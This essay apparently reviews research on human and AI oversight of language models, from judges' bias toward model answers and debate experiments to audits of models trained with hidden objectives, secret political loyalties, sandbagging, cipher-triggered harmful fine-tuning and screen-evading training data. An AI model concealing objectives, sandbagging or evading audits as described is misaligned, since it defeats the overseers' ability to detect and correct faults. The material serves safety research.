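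Even the 72 catches overstate how well judges spotted errors. In 20, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation, so the judge only had to agree. Recchia and colleagues attributed another 12 to other causes, such as judges who learned nothing useful or entered the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, judges got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. Counting only those 40, judges caught 21% of the errors.

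### Reading both sides

Before questioning the model, half the judges also read two short arguments it had written, one for each answer. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but the difference was not significant. When the model was wrong, judges who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not.

These results are compatible because the model's errors made up only a quarter of the questions. If both groups did equally well when the model was right, a 4-point difference overall would mean a 16-point difference in the share of errors caught. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

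The arguments may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers also told this group that at least one of the two arguments must contain a problem, such as bad logic or an invented fact. They told the other group only that the model was sometimes wrong. Knowing that there is a flaw gives judges a stronger reason to look for one, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the arguments.

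Judges who read both sides also gave probabilities for their final answers that were further from the truth on average. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group trusted the model more, which helped on the three-quarters of questions where the model was right.

### Twenty minutes of research

Judges in the first study spent about seven minutes on each question and had only the model to consult. For the second study, the researchers hired 106 British freelancers, who each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions over several weeks. The model was right on 36 and wrong on 12. For each question, judges estimated the probability of every answer three times: before seeing the model's choice, after reading its argument, and after about 20 minutes of online research without AI.

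Half of them also saw six questions, written by the same model, that they could research to check its answer. For the Lojban sentence, the questions began with the exact meanings of the two words that differed.

The judges with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. They may still have rejected some, since a judge who caught four of the 12 errors and wrongly rejected four or five of the 36 right answers would get the same score.

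Another ten people did the research without seeing the model's answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 judges who saw the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Relying on a model that is right 75% of the time would narrow the range of scores by helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones, but ten people are too few to establish that this happened.

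The list of questions to research may have failed because the questions were not very good. For each of the 12 wrong answers, an expert judged which of the six questions would help a non-expert find the truth. *Confirmation Bias*, the shorter published version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 39% would have helped, and only 55% of those the model had marked as high priority. People who had the list moved less towards the model's answer when that answer was right, but no less when it was wrong. The practice exercise in He and colleagues' experiment had the same effect.

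### Finding nothing against the model

Judges were more confident in the model's answers after their research than before it, even when those answers were wrong. This was also true of the last 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat.

Judges' written explanations suggest how this happened. One judge accepted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and felt that the probability could have been 100%. Another could not settle a legal question and sided with the model "as more often than not, AI is correct".

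Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But it is reasonable to become somewhat more confident in an answer when a search finds nothing against it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 25 of them wrong, and searches expose 10 of the wrong ones without casting doubt on any right one. Of the 90 answers that survive, 75 are right, so a judge should raise their confidence in each, including the 15 undetected errors, from 75% to 83%.

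The judge's average confidence across all the wrong answers should still go down. In this example, confidence falls to zero for 10 of them and rises to 83% for the other 15, for an average of 50%. Recchia and colleagues' judges became more confident in wrong answers on average, so they seem to have read too much into finding nothing, or into finding support for some minor claim in the model's argument.

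It is less clear that the judges' belief about the model caused this. The researchers told all the judges the same thing, so there was no comparison group with a lower opinion of the model. Web pages that were misleading or hard for a beginner to follow could also have led the judges to the wrong answer. If people who never saw the model's answers were wrong just as often on the same 12 questions, the difficulty of researching them would explain the errors better than bias would.

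### Judges who already know some of the answers

An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, gave a more hopeful result. People who answered difficult multiple-choice questions while talking to a language model did better than the model alone and better than people without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people tended to answer less accurately when they sent the model more messages. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

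The researchers think people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. In a hypothetical example, a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 70% of both those 30 and the other 70. If the person answers the 30 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, 49 of which are right, they get 79 right in total. The model alone gets 70, so the person can outscore it without noticing any flaws in its answers.

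The benefit shrinks as models improve. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy reaches about 97%, a gain of less than two percentage points. If the model also has all the information the person has, the gain disappears.

The transcripts don't prove that people followed this strategy. Hard questions probably take more messages and produce more wrong answers, which would create the same pattern even if cross-examination helped. The pattern didn't appear in the other task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. They could not have known those answers in advance, yet they did better with the model's help. The reanalysis therefore explains at most part of the original result.

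### Advisers who argue for the wrong side

Other researchers have tried to help judges by having two experts debate. The experts argue for opposite answers, and a non-expert judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

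In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science fiction stories that only the experts could read. The experts were people, many of them from a university debate team, and could show the judge short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In about half of the consultancies that misled a judge, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant, who was arguing for the wrong answer.

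*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the experts and found a similar gap. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. An AI judge became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were.

In both experiments, the researchers assigned the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This makes the comparison with debate fair, since a debate always has one expert on each side. But it also means that the judge can learn nothing from the consultant's recommendation without examining the argument.

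Michael and colleagues' judges were well placed to judge how often consultants were right. The 19 participants took turns as judges and experts, so they had been assigned sides themselves, and they saw the right answer after each session. Khan and colleagues' judges did not know which side a consultant had been given, and after their training they got no feedback that would have shown them how often consultants were right. Recchia and colleagues gave their judges a reason for trust that neither of these groups had.

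### When accepting everything works

The benefit of evaluating each answer instead of accepting them all depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Michael and colleagues' judges caught about 60% of the human consultants who argued for the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy of 74% implies that they rejected about 12% of those who argued for the right one. The table applies these two rates to advisers with different error rates.

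| Adviser wrong | Accuracy if the judge accepts everything | Accuracy with these catch and false-alarm rates | Errors the judge should catch to make the fewest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 76% |
| 25% | 75% | 81% | 48% |
| 5% | 95% | 87% | 9% |

When the adviser is wrong half the time, this judge is 24 percentage points more accurate than someone who accepts every answer. When the adviser is wrong only 5% of the time, the judge is 8 points less accurate, because there are many more right answers to reject by mistake. The two are equally accurate when about one answer in six is wrong.

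The last column uses the earlier rule for the best cut-off and assumes that the judge's sensitivity stays the same. A judge who correctly believes that an adviser is right 95% of the time, and only wants to be right as often as possible, should let through nine in ten errors. To an observer, this would look just like automation bias. This policy would be wrong wherever a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, as it often is when people oversee AI.

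A method that beats consultancy when the adviser is wrong half the time may therefore fail to beat simply accepting a good model's answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that debate beat consultancy on all their tasks, but they consider consultancy with assigned sides a weak baseline for this reason. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than when a leading model chose its own answer and argued for it.

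Assigning sides also changes what the errors look like. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 was bad at defending an answer that the story contradicted, and judges could spot its clumsy lies. A model that picks a wrong answer because it has misread the evidence may give a much more natural argument for it.

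Kenton and colleagues tested this kind of error by letting the consultant choose which answer to argue for, with weaker AI models as judges. The judges were as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. When a second model argued against the choice, the judges caught many more of the wrong choices and did slightly worse on the right ones. Recchia and colleagues' human judges also did better on the model's errors after reading arguments for both answers. Reading the opposing argument may therefore help even when the model is usually right.

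Judges may also need to hear an opposing argument to avoid becoming overconfident. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a consultancy in which the consultant was right half the time. Among judges with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did (20.0% against 9.9%). Judges can evidently grow more confident in a wrong answer even when the adviser's record doesn't justify trust.

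None of these experiments varied what judges believed about the adviser while keeping its answers the same. Recchia and colleagues' materials would suit such a test. Researchers could tell one group that the model is right half the time and another that it is right three-quarters of the time, show both the same 48 answers, and count missed errors and false alarms separately.

### AI reviewers and a tool's assurances

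AI systems that review code can also be too ready to accept reassurance. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) ran 16,572 audits in which language models looked for security flaws in C and C++ code, usually with notes from an automated code checker. They made some of the notes false. When a note falsely said that a safety check was present, models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than with true notes about the same operations. When a note falsely said that a check was missing, no model became significantly less accurate. By a conservative count, one DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. Yet when asked to verify each claim separately, it refuted the two kinds about equally often (79% and 76%), so it could recognise most false assurances but often didn't check them. Presenting the assurances as unverified claims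 seemed to help at first, but the improvement was smaller and no longer significant on new code. Verifying the claims in a separate step and then showing the model which ones had failed worked better, raising the share of flaws it found despite false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by half as much, which could have been chance.

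## Audit teams with and without a model's training data

The judges in Recchia and colleagues' study knew only that the model was usually right. Some auditors can read a model's training examples, which may number in the tens of thousands. They have to find the revealing ones and work out what the model would have learned from them. These auditors also judge the whole model rather than individual answers, so they miss an error when they pass a faulty model and raise a false alarm when they flag a sound one.

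### A model with a secret objective

Marks and colleagues ran such an audit as a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025. A red team gave a language model a fault, the objective of reward hacking, and trained it to keep that objective secret. Four other teams then tried to find the fault without being told what it was.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) puts the success rate of direct questioning at 0% under realistic conditions, whereas tools that show which concepts are active inside a model could recover its objective.

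Three successes in four attempts would not be very surprising whether such teams succeed 40% or 95% of the time. The result is even weaker evidence about what helped. Suppose the three successful teams had all searched the training data and the fourth could not. Even if the data made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without the data.

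The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, so the game could not measure false alarms. Repeating the game with more people is hard. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, that they vary in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible.

### The same game played by AI agents

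Anthropic therefore gave the game to an AI agent, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like. The agent could chat with the model, inspect its internal activity and search its training data by meaning. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts.

The researchers say the data search and the tools for inspecting the model's internals were key to winning. This is the best evidence that the audit depended on training data, but it comes from AI agents, which Anthropic warns sometimes struggle with tasks a person wouldn't, such as keeping track of a long investigation. A tool that makes up for such a weakness may matter less to a human team. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be higher than it would be on an unfamiliar model.

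The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Its success rate rose from 13% to 42% when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. With only four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is already 43% (1 − 0.87⁴), so four would do as well as the pooled copies if someone could always recognise the right answer. Either the copies tended to fail in the same way, or pooling lost some of the right answers.

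### Detection rates with and without the data

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. AI companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data, and a customer can use this to remove a model's safeguards. The researchers prepared eight models with harmful fine-tuning and five with benign. An AI agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

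The table shows how many audits of harmful models flagged the model when the cut-off allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of benign models. "All tools" adds a summary of the whole dataset, a safety test that the agent could adapt to the suspected attack, and the ability to run code.

| What the agent could use | Caught, 1% false alarms | Caught, 5% false alarms | d′ at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
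| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.2 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 1.5 |
| Both | 20.3% | 40.4% | 1.4 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% | 1.9 |

The false-alarm rate is the same throughout each column, so the agents with the data were better at telling harmful models from benign ones, not just more likely to call any model harmful. An agent that could only ask questions did about as well as guessing.

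The 5% column is more reliable than the 1% column. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single audit, and one unusually high score can shift the cut-off a long way. For example, the agent with every tool except code execution caught 4.2% at the 1% cut-off but 59.5% at the 5% cut-off.

The training data helped mainly because the agent could use it to work out what to ask. Many of the harmful models gave safe answers to ordinary questions and misbehaved only when prompted in a particular way. One had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. In one audit, the agent worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models a harmful question. The original gave a confused reply, and the fine-tuned model answered the question. An agent without the data would have had to guess both that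 there was a cipher and which one it was.

Surprisingly, the agent did no better when it could question the models as well as read their training data. One reason may be that questioning also gave it more ways to find evidence against a benign model. Egler and colleagues note that a strong auditor can get even a benign model to misbehave. Some of the alarms about benign models were justified, since harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. For instance, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful.

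Access to the training data also doesn't mean the agent has read all of it. In one of the attacks, only 1% of the training examples were harmful, and the agent could open just one example at a time. Its audits lasted about 20 turns, so if it spent every turn opening a random example, it would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. It started to catch this attack when it had a summary of the whole dataset.

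### Auditors told part of the story

Auditors may get a few facts about a model's training but not the data itself. Lamerton and Roger varied these facts in steps. They trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user had extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act on them about 70% of the time. It otherwise behaved normally.

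The researchers then tried five ways of getting a model to reveal its loyalty, such as asking directly or writing the opening words of its answer. They wrote the prompts to reflect different amounts of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate of any method on any model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and when this one shows its loyalty | 0% |
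| That models can have secret loyalties, and whom this one favours | 17% |

Each rate comes from 30 responses, so the 17% is five responses. Across all the methods and the four models trained on undiluted data (the fourth was a variant of the middle size), auditors who knew the politician's name exposed the loyalty in about 5% of responses. That rate is still low, but the name helped more than any other fact. An auditor who knows only that the model responds to extremists has to try one politician after another, while one who knows the name can start with the right conversations. From a general fact, such as the warning that a model was "trained to please", an auditor can't tell where to look.

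Reading the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how concerning 100 randomly chosen training conversations were, and it picked out harmful ones even when they were a small part of the data. Its ratings became less reliable as the researchers mixed in more ordinary conversations. In the version with the most ordinary conversations, about 3% of the data was harmful, so a sample of 100 would contain about three harmful conversations. These results aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because noticing an alarming conversation is easier than establishing what the model learned from it.

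Knowing which training method the developers used could also help auditors choose suitable tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, and had an AI agent investigate each one with different tools. They taught some models the behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations, then trained all of them not to confess. One tool had the models continue many pieces of plain text instead of chatting. The agent succeeded in 87% of its investigations of the easier document-trained models when it used this tool. No tool raised its success rate by more than about two percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations. The experiment did not test whether auditors who know the training method choose better tools.

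### Leads that cost auditors the answer

A clue about a model can also make auditors miss faults they would otherwise have found. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this when they gave their agent summaries of results from Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in many invented scenarios. The agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%.

The summaries described the model's behaviour, not its training, but they worked much like a list of known failures. They helped the agent recognise some faults but made it miss others more often. For models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, the agent recognised the fault in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it did so in only 37 of 64, down from 60. The total for the two behaviours barely changed, from 77 to 78.

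Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that didn't. Half of the agents with summaries asked questions to test ideas from Petri that the other agents almost never considered, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Petri's standard scenarios mostly offer chances for dramatic sabotage, so the agents that read the summaries came to expect a faulty model to behave that way.

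Another tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and agents spent their time investigating these confessions. The agents could submit ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was right. The false leads therefore only wasted their time, but in a real audit each wrong guess could also become a false finding.

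Human auditors have made false findings too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which a team of three or four people examined five models. Two of the models were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities during tests. The auditors did not know how the red team had trained any of the models. After 160 person-hours, they had caught one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three benign ones.

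The red team had given the benign models strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the auditors mistook these for signs of sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging all five. Auditors with the training data might have recognized the habits as decoys, but no team had that data, so the study can't compare audits with and without it. Taylor and colleagues also say that one team and a handful of models are too few to give reliable detection rates.

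Auditors do not always need the training data. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one Anthropic researcher examined reports on five models and correctly identified the three saboteurs within two hours. An automated agent had about 2,100 test conversations to draw on, but its scores and summary had exposed only one of the three. However, these saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and some wrote in their reasoning that they meant to sabotage the company. Taylor and colleagues' red team had set out to deceive the auditors. Training data should be most valuable in a case like theirs, where a model's behaviour is a poor guide to its faults.

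### Finding what the training story predicts

Auditors who know the full details of a model's training may also be able to produce the fault they expect in a model that never had that training. This happened when Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both the politician's name and the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. When Petri audited the smallest loyalty-trained model, people who read the conversations found apparently loyal behaviour in 40% of 20 audits. They found it in 70% of audits of the same model without the loyalty training.

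Someone who had audited only the trained model would have taken the 40% as confirmation that it was loyal. The comparison shows that, at this model size, auditors could not use the conversations to distinguish a loyal model from one that went along with a leading question. The five simpler methods never produced such a false positive on untrained models when the auditor did not have full information.

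To address this, Lamerton and Roger also tested hypotheses they knew were false. They repeated the fully informed audit of the middle-sized model, replacing the politician it was trained to be loyal to with four others. With the simpler methods, the model appeared loyal to the original politician in 18% of responses and to the others in 4% to 8%. An auditor with a theory about any model could similarly check whether the same questions seem to reveal a fault that nobody trained into it.

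Detection also improved when Egler and colleagues had one agent review the reports of ten others, all with access to the data and the models, before making its own assessment. With no false alarms allowed, the detection rate rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single agent may rely too heavily on the first examples it opens, and ten agents are less likely to all open the same ones.

### Training data that looks harmless

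All of this assumes that the fault has left a visible trace in the data, and some faults don't. One of Egler and colleagues' harmful models was trained only on lists of numbers written by another model that was already misaligned. The numbers contained no hint of the problem, and the agent caught this model less often than any other.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a safety screen for training data, similar to those that Anthropic uses. They told a Claude model to write data that would pass the screen but still make a small research model misaligned. The Claude model succeeded when given enough attempts.

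The game was deliberately one-sided, because Claude could practise against the screen it had to pass. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary data would get past a screen, but more useful for judging what an auditor can conclude from a pass. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 datasets would make a model misaligned, and that a screen stops nine of them and no others. Only one of the 991 that pass is harmful, so a pass is reassuring. But if the people behind the harmful datasets can keep revising them until they pass, all ten get through, and a dataset that has passed is exactly as likely to be harmful as one that nobody screened.

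Screening training data can show whether the examples look bad, but an auditor needs to know what a model would learn from them, which is harder. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) addresses this problem by predicting a model's failures before training from the data, the model and the setting where it will be tested. Its forecasts were significantly better than chance. When the researchers used them to edit real training data, the resulting models often gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether their behavior improved.
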